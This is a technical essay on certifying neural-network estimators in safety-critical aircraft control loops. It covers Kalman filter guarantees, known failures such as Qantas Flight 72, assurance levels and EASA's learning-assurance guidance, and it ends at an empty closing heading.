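# Certifying machine-learned estimators in safety-critical control loops

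## What a classical estimator guarantees and what a learned one does not

An estimator is the part of a control system that works out from sensor readings the quantities the rest of the system acts on, such as where a vehicle is, how fast it is moving, and what lies ahead of it. No sensor supplies these quantities exactly. A satellite receiver gives a position with an error of some metres, and a camera gives only a grid of brightness values. Since the 1960s engineers have estimated these quantities with algorithms based on an explicit mathematical model, the best known being the Kalman filter. A classical estimator of this kind comes with a calculation of its error that an engineer can carry out before the vehicle moves. A learned estimator, usually a neural network trained on examples, has no such calculation, but it can do things that no classical filter does, such as finding a runway or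 a pedestrian in a camera image.

The difference matters most when a system needs approval. In certification, an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines the evidence that a design is safe and accepts or refuses it. The rules for that examination developed around components whose intended behaviour was written down. To judge what could replace those rules for a neural network, we need to know fairly precisely what the older methods provide and where they have failed.

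### The control loop on approach

In a control loop, sensors take measurements, an estimator computes the vehicle's state from them, a controller chooses a command based on the estimate, and the vehicle responds. Then the sensors measure again.

For example, an aircraft on final approach may have a camera in its nose that takes several images a second. A network marks the corners of the runway in each image, and geometry converts their pixel positions into the aircraft's height, distance from the runway and sideways offset from the centreline. A filter smooths the offsets over time, and the autopilot banks the aircraft to bring the offset to zero. The developers state the network's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they built it for, such as daylight and a paved runway with painted markings. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean chose visual landing guidance as the example for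 their first joint study of neural networks in aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) continued that study with a network that detects other air traffic.

Because the loop is closed, an estimation error changes the estimator's later inputs. If the estimate places the aircraft 3 m left of the centreline when it is exactly on it, the autopilot flies 3 m to the right, and the next image is taken from there. A large enough error brings the aircraft to viewpoints it would never have reached with a correct estimate, and the developers may have collected no images from those viewpoints.

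### Predict and update

A Kalman filter stores an estimate and the variance of that estimate, the average squared error it should have if the model is right. With each new measurement it goes through two steps. Consider only the sideways offset, in metres. The model has two parts. Between one image and the next, gusts change the offset by a random amount with mean zero and variance Q. The camera and network then deliver a measurement z, which equals the true offset plus a random error with mean zero and variance R. All these random amounts are independent of one another. Writing x for the estimate and P for its variance, the steps are:

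- Predict: x⁻ = x and P⁻ = P + Q. The estimate stays where it was, and its variance grows because the gusts have had time to act.
- Update: ν = z − x⁻, then K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), then x = x⁻ + Kν and P = (1 − K)P⁻. The quantity ν is the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the prediction. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

A real landing filter tracks position, velocity and attitude together and uses the autopilot's commands in its prediction. Vectors and matrices replace the single numbers, but the two steps are the same.

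Let Q be 1 m² and R be 2 m². Suppose the filter starts with a variance of 100 m², which represents almost no knowledge of the offset. The variance falls to 1.96 m² after one measurement, 1.19 after two, 1.05 after three and 1.01 after four. It converges to a value that a further round of predict and update leaves unchanged. To find this value, we substitute the update into the prediction, which gives P⁻ = 2P⁻/(P⁻ + 2) + 1 for the predicted variance P⁻. This simplifies to (P⁻)² − P⁻ − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is P⁻ = 2 m². The gain is then 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, and the variance after each update is 1 m². The filtered offset therefore has a standard deviation of 1 m, compared with 1.4 m for a single camera measurement.

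The formulas for P and K do not contain the measurements, so an engineer can calculate the filter's accuracy before any flight, and how much a better camera would improve it. Under the stated assumptions, no other linear estimator has a smaller variance, and if the random errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, no estimator of any kind does. The effect of a wrong starting value fades, because each update halves the error that remains from it. In larger filters, this effect also fades under two conditions that an engineer can check from the matrices alone. The measurements must over time reveal every component of the state that does not die away by itself, and the modelled disturbances must affect every such component.

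### The innovation test and what it cannot detect

The model also predicts how the innovations should behave, so the filter can check itself. In the example, their mean should be zero, their variance should be P⁻ + R = 4 m², and successive innovations should be uncorrelated. A common test divides the squared innovation by its predicted variance and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 3.84 gives false alarms on 5 per cent of measurements when the model is correct. In the example, an innovation larger than 3.92 m in either direction exceeds this threshold. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway and the measurement jumps by 20 m, the innovation is about ten standard deviations from zero and the filter can discard the measurement. Innovations that scatter too widely over a minute or so suggest that Q or R is wrong.

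Suppose the measurements now have a constant error of 3 m to one side, perhaps because the camera mount has bent or the network misplaces the centreline on a runway with one worn edge. With a gain of 0.5, each update moves the average estimate half of the remaining distance towards the shifted measurements.

| Measurements since the bias began | Average innovation (m) | Average error of the estimate (m) | Chance of an alarm |
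|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 32% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 2.81 | 5% |
| Many | 0 | 3.00 | 5% |

After half a dozen images the estimate is off by 3 m and the innovations average zero again, so the alarm rate is back at the false-alarm rate. The computed variance is still 1 m², because measurements do not enter its formula, but the true mean squared error has risen to 1 + 9 = 10 m². A band of 3 m either side of the estimate should contain the true offset 99.7 per cent of the time, but now does so only about half the time. The autopilot steers the estimate to zero, so it holds the aircraft 3 m off the centreline.

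A better test on the same innovations would not detect the bias, because an aircraft at offset zero with a 3 m bias produces the same measurements as an aircraft at offset 3 m without one. Distinguishing the two cases requires a second source with independent errors, such as a radio beam from the runway or a satellite receiver with its own integrity check.

A mechanic can measure the misalignment of a bent mount on the ground, and a designer can bound it. The same kind of error is harder to rule out in a network, and there is reason to expect it. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a network which no longer learns in service is deterministic, so an input that once produced a wrong answer will always produce the same wrong answer. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are nearly identical, so their errors will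 tend to be nearly identical too. The filter's formulas assume that measurement errors are independent from one image to the next. When the network is wrong about a scene, that assumption fails, and averaging over many images removes much less error than the computed variance implies.

### What goes when a network comes in

Under its assumptions, a classical filter has an explicit specification, consisting of its model and equations. Its error can be computed in advance, and its estimate converges under certain conditions. Its innovations provide a self-check. Its program is short enough for a reviewer to trace each line to an equation and each equation to a requirement.

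How many of the five still hold depends on what the network replaces. In the landing example, it replaces the sensor processing that turns an image into a measured position, which then goes to an ordinary Kalman filter. A more radical design replaces the filter itself with a network that takes in the whole sequence of images and outputs position and velocity directly. A network can also replace a decision table, a precomputed list that assigns an action to each combination of inputs, as in some collision-avoidance systems. The purpose is usually to save memory or computing time.

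| Property | Network replaces sensor processing | Network replaces the filter | Network replaces a decision table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit specification | Lost for the step from image to position | The state still has a definition, the method of computing it has none | Kept, since the table is the specification |
| Error computable in advance | Only if tests supply a trustworthy R | Lost | Measurable at every table entry, open between entries |
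| Conditions for convergence | Hold for the filter, given well-behaved network errors | Lost | The loop needs a new analysis |
| Self-check | Kept, but blind to steady errors | Lost, unless the network also predicts its next measurement | The table had none |
| Traceable code | Lost for the weights | Lost for the weights | Lost for the weights |

The loss of the specification is the most fundamental of these, because it is the reason for using a network. Cima and colleagues define supervised learning as the search for an approximation to a function that nobody can easily implement, using pairs of inputs and correct outputs. No equation defines which arrangements of a few million pixels show a runway and where it is, so the examples take the equation's place. An engineer can require the answer to be right within 2 m, but cannot derive the network from that requirement the way one derives the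 gain of 0.5 from Q and R.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, describe how deep networks weaken the usual certification evidence. People cannot interpret a network's weights, which breaks the link from requirement to implementation. Code coverage also becomes uninformative. Testers of conventional software show that their tests have run every branch of the program, because an untested branch may hide an error. In a network, every neuron takes part to some degree in every computation, so a single test image achieves 100 per cent coverage and establishes almost nothing. Training and flight also happen on different computers, and small numerical differences can arise between them.

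A network that replaces an existing algorithm is easier to check, because its developer can run the old algorithm on as many inputs as they like and compare the answers. For example, Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a compact network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computation. The runway detector has no such reference algorithm. The correct answers for comparison come from surveyed runway positions or from people who label images, so their number depends on how much surveying and labeling somebody has paid for.

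### Where the analysis did not protect

A classical estimator's guarantees hold for the model used in the analysis. Real systems can differ from that model in well-documented ways, so analysis alone does not make the estimator safe.

The mildest is nonlinearity. The Kalman filter's equations assume that measurements depend linearly on the state, and most do not. Engineers then use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the true curve with its tangent at the current estimate. Suppose the network measures the apparent width of a 45 m wide runway in a camera image, and that width in pixels is 45,000 divided by the distance in metres. The aircraft is 3,000 m away, so the measured width is 15 pixels, with a standard deviation of half a pixel. The filter starts from an estimate of 2,000 m with a standard deviation of 1,000 m, which matches its actual error. One update along the tangent moves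 the estimate to about 2,665 m and shrinks the computed standard deviation to 44 m, but the actual error is 335 m, more than seven times as large. A second image from the same distance brings the estimate to only about 2,740 m and the computed standard deviation to 39 m, so the filter corrects itself far too slowly. The innovation test would probably detect the problem here at the second image, where the innovation is about 3.3 standard deviations from zero. But the computed variance, which was the filter's main advantage, is now itself an approximation, and no general theorem bounds how wrong it can be.

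John Doyle found a more surprising gap in 1978, in a case where everything was linear. A controller designed to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort tolerates large modelling errors when its input is the true state. According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, the loop remains stable even if the strength of the actuators falls to half the assumed value or rises without limit. In practice the controller has to act on an estimate, so designers put a Kalman filter in front of it. The combination is called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian). Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* showed that it has no guaranteed margins, even though the controller and the filter are each optimal.

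The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let m be the ratio of the actuator's real strength to its strength in the model. The loop can be stable only if m is below 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Here q is the designer's weight on deviations, and σ is the intensity of the disturbances. With both equal to 1, an actuator 5.6 per cent stronger than modelled destabilises the loop. With both equal to 1,000, less than a tenth of a per cent is enough. The margin shrinks as the designer asks for tighter control and as the filter relies more heavily on its measurements. Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each design separately, and suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter's model, which gives up some optimality under the original model in return for robustness. Even a provably optimal estimator and controller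 may form a loop that a small modelling error destabilises, so a learned estimator's low average error on test images cannot by itself support a claim about the landing.

Explicit logic can also be wrong. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 ft, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report on a three-year investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reconstructs the algorithm responsible.

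The algorithm estimated the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Above a certain angle a wing stalls, and the flight computers push the nose down to prevent it. Three units supplied the angle, each with its own sensor. For most quantities the computers used the middle one of three values, a robust choice. For this one they did not, because two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. In a sideslip both could be wrong together and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers instead averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, and the designers added protections:

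- If either value strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a value stayed out of line for more than one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers took one fresh average, without comparing the sensors again and without the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

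During the flight, unit 1 began to emit false spikes. One spike, shorter than a second, started the 1.2-second hold, and another was present when the hold ended. The true angle was about 2.3° and the spike 50.6°, so the new average was roughly 26°. The computers responded with 10° of nose-down elevator, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Airbus introduced the 1.2-second hold to fix a flaw in the original design, which came from the smaller A320. In December 1991, a test flight showed that the original algorithm could reject the one correct sensor. Airbus redesigned it and put the new version through safety assessment, simulation and testing. Its engineers considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could cope with them. The final safety assessment of the flight control system, which was more than 2,000 pages long,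 listed one way a falsely high angle could cause a nose-down command: two units failing at once, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The supplier of the units had not identified repeated undetected spikes as a possible failure. According to the ATSB, the manufacturer also considered it impractical to test every combination of inputs to such a system.

The software was explicit and traceable, and its developers had worked to the strictest level of rigour then in force. It did what its requirements prescribed, but the requirements were wrong. Because the algorithm was explicit, engineers could afterwards state the exact input pattern it mishandled and reproduce the elevator movements in simulation. They could also establish that the A320 and A380 would not have suffered in the same way, since their algorithms have no hold period, and Airbus rewrote the algorithm that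 had one. A network has no equivalent of the 1.2-second hold period. Its developers can add the failing input to the training data and retrain it, but that also changes its behaviour on other inputs, and nobody can identify where in the network the error was.

### Severity, probability and rigour

The Airbus assessors had classed the nose-down command as "hazardous", one of five classes that aviation uses. Certification starts from such judgements. The applicant lists what each function could do wrong, which, as *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains, includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss. For a landing camera, a position that is wrong by 20 m but looks normal is far more dangerous than one that disappears from the display at 60 m, because the pilot can respond to the disappearance by going around.

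The severity of each failure condition then determines how often it may occur. The current American guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets the targets below as averages per flight hour over the life of all aircraft of a type. The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously the applicant must develop the software involved.

| Severity | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | DAL |
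|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries, significantly more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

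In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from a fairly rough calculation. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), regulators held that serious accidents from system failures should occur at most once in ten million flight hours, assumed arbitrarily that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the rate by that number. The Flight 72 event occurred once in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the range allowed for a hazardous condition.

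Cars have a comparable scale that runs in the opposite direction. Under the international standard ISO 26262, developers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how well a driver could still control the car. Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level. Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed gets the highest rating on all three and is therefore ASIL D. Lowering any one rating by a step lowers the level by one letter. As in aviation, the level determines both the numerical targets for random hardware faults and how rigorous the development work must be.

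The hourly targets apply to hardware that wears out or breaks at measurable rates. Software doesn't wear out or break. Its faults are present from the first day, and whether they show depends on the inputs. Because the inputs arrive more or less at random, one can still define a failure rate, but demonstrating a very low one is hard. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the program handles K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). A flight control program processes about ten inputs per second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the failure probability of that flight at 10⁻⁹, p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The mean time to failure is then 10¹⁰ hours, which is more than a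 million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with ten thousand copies running in parallel.

Extrapolating from the debugging record does not avoid impractically long testing. In one of the experiments that Butler and Finelli re-examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six corrections. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last error would take 340,000 years. They allow an exception for slow functions, though a landing system is not one. If a program handles one input a day in service and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could demonstrate the same target in 16 months.

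Aviation regulators therefore rely on a disciplined development process. In 1988 guidance quoted by the ATSB, the FAA called it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development, and accepted such a process in place of a number. The process covers written requirements, reviews, tests that trace back to requirements, and control over every change, with more required as the level rises from E to A. The FAA gives a similar reason in its current guidance: exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems is impossible or impractical, so applicants may use development assurance to minimise errors. The relationship between the two scales is less clear than the table suggests. When Airbus objected that a 2016 rule proposal treated assurance levels as safety objectives, EASA replied that for development errors "extremely improbable" translates into a level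 of confidence in the process, such as DAL A. This convention is not evidence that software developed to level A fails less than once in a billion hours.

Specialists in software reliability have long argued about whether it was right to give up a numerical reliability figure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, sides with the sceptics and finds that only relatively modest reliability claims can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that a figure will often be unobtainable, but demonstrates that one can be obtained in at least one meaningful case. Since standards are unlikely to demand what is only sometimes possible, a developer who merely follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. On either view, testing still cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for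 a fast control program.

Learned components do not fit this division, because their errors resemble both kinds of failure. The errors are systematic, like software faults, but how often they occur depends on the mix of inputs, and developers already measure networks by their error rates. Pai defines a network's failure probability as the summed probability of all the inputs on which it is wrong, and expects regulators to ask for both a DAL for the development process and a numerical target for the error rate. In Pai's example, a network detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. Its failure is minor and the target is 10⁻³ per hour, which a few thousand hours of representative recordings could plausibly support. A landing system whose error could destroy the aircraft would face a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and at that level Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to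 the network as it does to any other program. Conventional software relies instead on a development process that begins with a written specification of the function, but no such specification exists for locating a runway in an image.

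## Learning assurance: how aviation regulators extend development assurance

Regulators approve conventional aviation software largely based on traceability. Developers record which lines of code implement each requirement. Reviewers then check the record for requirements that no code implements, which indicate missing functions, and for code that serves no requirement, which may make the program do something unspecified.

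In the landing system, this method suits the geometry step that converts pixel positions into a sideways offset. One requirement gives the formula, a dozen lines of code compute it, and a reviewer can compare the two. The code that runs the network supplying the pixel positions only multiplies, adds and compares numbers in a fixed order, and it would be much the same for a network trained for a different task. The ability to find runways lies in several million weights. A weight of 0.0317 in the twelfth layer has no requirement of its own, and changing it would shift the output slightly on almost every image.

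*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, identifies the same problem. The machine develops the low-level design, so that design does not trace directly to functional needs. A team could still trace the code for each multiplication to the drawing of the network's layers, but even a complete and accurate record of this would not show whether the aircraft can find a runway.

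### What learning assurance adds

In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust enough. An error in the learning process might be a mislabelled image or a test set that overlaps the training set. Aviation's definition of development assurance is almost the same but concerns errors in requirements, design and implementation.

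The words about generalising have no counterpart in the older definition. A conventional program needs no separate evidence that it generalises, because a formula that is right for one offset is right for the next. A network does need that evidence, because its success on images it has already seen is only a weak indication of how it will perform on new ones.

Learning assurance supplements development assurance. It applies to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of hardware and software items that contains at least one learned model and the processing before and after it. In the landing system, the constituent could consist of the image preparation, the network and the geometry code. The geometry code and the autopilot still go through conventional development assurance.

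EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with the right detail and timing. The right detail depends on who needs the explanation. An engineer investigating a bad estimate may want to know which parts of the image influenced it, while a pilot at 200 ft needs to know whether to trust the guidance. Explanations can help developers find errors, so EASA groups explainability for engineers with learning assurance, but neither guarantees the other. A formula with five coefficients is easy to explain but may be badly wrong, and a network can meet every accuracy target without anyone understanding how.

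### The W-shaped process on the landing example

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side shows requirements being refined down to code, and the right side shows testing, from single modules up to the whole system. EASA and Daedalean joined two Vs into a W in their first project, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020. In the first V, developers train a model and check it. In the second, they turn that model into software on the aircraft's computer and check it again.

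The landing team starts with requirements. It describes the operational domain, which is the conditions in which the aircraft will use the function, and refines it into the network's ODD by adding parameters that affect only the camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The allowed range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, the network may have to work from 3,000 m in clear air but only from 1,500 m in haze. EASA also expects requirements on security, data recording and how the system will detect inputs outside the ODD.

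Much of what tracing used to establish now depends on this list of conditions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft, reports that EASA calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer cannot name the rule that produced an output, but can show that the input lay within the declared limits. This is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on how complete the list is. If nobody thought to include low sun reflecting off wet tarmac, no later step is certain to test for it. EASA relies on subject experts to review the parameters and their ranges. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticises the lack of further guidance for developers on defining these domains and proposes its own method.

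The requirements also cover the data, including their origin, resolution and label accuracy. At 3,000 m, one pixel of the example camera corresponds to 3 m, so if labellers consistently place the runway one pixel too far left, the network learns a 3 m bias at that distance. The filter's innovation test misses steady errors like this one, and the network's test won't reveal it either if the same people labelled the test images in the same way. Surveyed runway positions, combined with a precise record of the aircraft's position, would reveal the bias.

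In data management, the team collects, labels and processes the images and divides them into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set for evaluating the chosen network. EASA asks that the sets be independent. If the team shuffles all its images and splits them at random, neighbouring frames from the same approach end up in both the training and the test set, and the test partly measures how well the network remembers its training images. Assigning each approach to a single set avoids this, and assigning each airport to a single set is stricter. For less critical applications, EASA may tolerate some shared data. It is harder to determine whether the images span the ODD, a question EASA has studied in the MLEAP research project.

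Before training starts, the team decides how it will measure performance, which network designs it will try, how it will choose among them, and which computers and software it will use for training. This step of the W-shaped process is called learning process management. During training, the team alternates between adjusting weights and checking candidate models on the validation set.

In learning process verification, the team runs the single chosen network on the test set to estimate how well it will perform on new images. EASA also looks to mathematical generalisation bounds for this estimate. The team passes any failures to the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on this set needs careful control. Suppose twenty networks each have a true error rate of 1 per cent, their errors are independent, and the team tests all of them on the same 10,000 independent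 images. Their measured error rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and the lowest of the twenty will on average be about 0.8 per cent. A team that keeps the best-scoring network and accurately reports its score will therefore understate its true error rate by about a fifth on average.

The second V starts with implementation. The team converts the network into a form the onboard computer can run, often with lower-precision numbers to save memory and time. Inference model verification then checks running time and memory use on that computer, as for any avionics software, and rechecks the network's accuracy.

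Independent data and learning verification rechecks the data. It should establish that the team used each set only for its intended purpose and that the images and labels meet the requirements set at the start of the process. For example, it should detect a test airport that was mistakenly included in the training set. Conventional verification of the complete system, including flight trials, follows.

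The team will repeat parts of the W many times. If the network does poorly on dusk images, the team may collect more of them or remove dusk from the ODD. EASA allows the second option because the ODD may be narrower than the operational domain, and a team may stop refining it once the network meets its performance requirements. The team can therefore narrow the specification to fit the network, whereas in conventional development the specification comes first and the product has to meet it. Removing dusk is acceptable only if the rest of the system does not use the network at dusk.

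### Showing that the deployed model behaves like the trained one

The landing team runs its large accuracy test on a workstation, whose arithmetic differs slightly from that of the aircraft's computer. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network performs millions of additions per image, and compilers and processors arrange them differently. They may also approximate functions such as the exponential differently. If these differences change the network's outputs appreciably, the workstation test does not establish its accuracy on the aircraft.

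One way to verify the deployed model is to repeat the whole accuracy test on the aircraft's computer. Another is to reproduce the training software's arithmetic bit for bit, which takes a lot of work and must be redone for each new version of that software. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a less laborious method. Their definition of semantics preservation requires the deployed model to meet every accuracy requirement that the trained model met. To show that it does, they calculate how far the two models' outputs can differ before any requirement fails.

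The triangle inequality bounds the deployed model's largest error. If f is the true offset, f₁ the trained model's estimate and f₂ the deployed model's, then |f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂| on every image. If the requirement is 2 m and the trained model's largest test error is 1.6 m, a difference of up to 0.4 m between the models still meets the requirement. The average error may also have a limit, say 0.2 m, with the trained model's at 0.1 m. The deployed model's average error equals the trained model's plus the average difference between them, so a difference of at most 0.1 m on every image is safe. The team calculates a margin for each requirement and adopts the smallest, here 0.1 m.

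When two of a detector's scores are almost equal, a tiny numerical change can make a correct answer wrong. The method then shifts the trained model's outputs by the permitted difference in the least favourable direction and recounts the correct answers.

Valot and colleagues applied the method to two networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 inputs. Its largest error on 4,288 test samples left a margin of 0.44 in the units of its output. The network also had to explain at least 83 per cent of the variation in weight and explained 84.1 per cent, which reduced the margin to 0.008. The table compares that margin with the largest difference they measured for several number formats.

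| Number format of the deployed model | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

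Of the two 16-bit floating-point formats, FP16 passes and BF16 fails, because FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and BF16 keeps only 8. A certifier would therefore need to know which 16-bit format the team used. The second network, which computes loads on the airframe, also passed on the embedded processor at 32 bits.

These cases are favourable because both networks are small. Even so, only the 32-bit versions ran on the embedded processor, while the reduced formats ran on an ordinary server. A network that processes camera images does far more arithmetic and is more likely to need reduced precision. The available tools are also immature. No code generator the team considered could handle a central operation of the weight estimator, so they rebuilt that network by hand in a modelling tool for avionics software.

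The two models could differ more on other inputs than they did on any of the 4,288 samples. Valot and colleagues suggest that EASA's objective, which limits this verification to the test set, may be neither sufficient nor appropriate. Their method compares the models with each other rather than with correct answers, so the landing team could extend the check to any number of unlabelled images.

### AI Levels and the limit at DAL C

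How much of this evidence an applicant must produce depends partly on how authority is divided between the human and the machine. EASA groups applications into three AI Levels.

| AI Level | Division of authority | Possible landing function |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system adds to what the pilot perceives | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | The system helps the pilot choose, and the pilot decides and acts | Recommends a go-around |
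| 2A | The system carries out actions towards the pilot's goal, and the pilot can override it | Steers the approach while the pilot watches |
| 2B | Pilot and system share a goal and can both make decisions, and the pilot can override | Works out a diversion together with the pilot |
| 3A | The system has full authority, and a human safeguards it remotely | Lands a cargo aircraft under remote supervision |
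| 3B | The system has full authority, and no human takes part | Lands the aircraft alone |

The AI Level and the DAL measure different things, so an application can have a low AI Level and still need a high DAL. An outline on a display is only Level 1A, but if pilots follow it in fog, a wrong outline could be hazardous, and the software behind it would need DAL B. Issue 2 would exclude this application, because EASA for now accepts only those in which no item of the AI/ML constituent requires DAL A or B. EASA's reasons are that experience with the guidance is still limited and that some of the most demanding objectives have no agreed means of compliance at the highest assurance levels. Unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, may not go beyond DAL D.

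Issue 2 also rules out one way around the limit. Aviation regulators normally let applicants develop an item less rigorously when an independent second item guards against the same failure. EASA does not permit such reductions inside an AI/ML constituent, so the landing team could not add a conventional check within the same constituent and lower the network's assurance level from B to C. The team can submit a system whose worst error would have at most a major effect, such as a display for clear weather, when the pilot can see the real runway.

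EASA intends to review the limit as experience grows, and its newer drafts may change it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the 2026 draft introduces a "net safety benefit". An application that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a fixed minimum. This would depart from Issue 2. If the limit stayed at level C, a level B function might then qualify because its required level had been lowered, even though the missing means of compliance still did not exist. The change has some justification, since a landing aid that prevents more accidents than it causes is worth having, but it requires evidence of prevented accidents, which is scarce for a new system.

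### From joint studies to proposed rules

EASA's second project with Daedalean, which ended in May 2021, examined the implementation half of the W along with explainability and safety assessment. EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 that December, and Issue 2 added Level 2 in March 2024. None of these documents is binding yet, but EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition is a requirement that a regulator writes for one project when the general rules do not cover a novel feature.

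EASA published the first text from its formal rulemaking on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems it has to carry over into aviation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular fields of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the task list rules in many such fields, including aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone airspace and aerodromes. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

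EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA still offered only the proposed version in early December 2026, so Issue 2 remains the latest completed edition, and its DAL C limit is the latest that EASA has settled on.

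Industry is writing its own standard in parallel. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, which described the gaps in existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared the learning objectives in the committee's draft with seven other standards and guidelines, including EASA's paper. Only three of the seven covered more than half of the draft's objectives. This shows how little agreement there was on what to ask of a developer, but it does not show that the draft was better, because the draft was the basis for comparison.

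SAE will publish the standard as ARP6983 and EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324. The first issue will cover only supervised models that no longer learn in service, up to DAL C. That matches EASA's limit for aircraft but is one level higher than its limit for air traffic control software, so EASA might not accept air traffic control software that follows the standard.

Progress has been slow. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, when SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for its half of the committee, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Companion reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so the first users of the standard will not have them.

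The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024 but does not seem to have followed it with detailed guidance comparable to EASA's. In August 2025, the FAA hosted the technical meeting at which the committee presented its draft. No learned estimator is publicly known to have been approved on a certified aircraft in the United States or Europe, at DAL C or any other level, though projects under special conditions may be further along than their owners have disclosed. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose companies would build such systems, still treat machine learning in safety-critical aircraft functions as a future step.

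### Does a good process show a good product?

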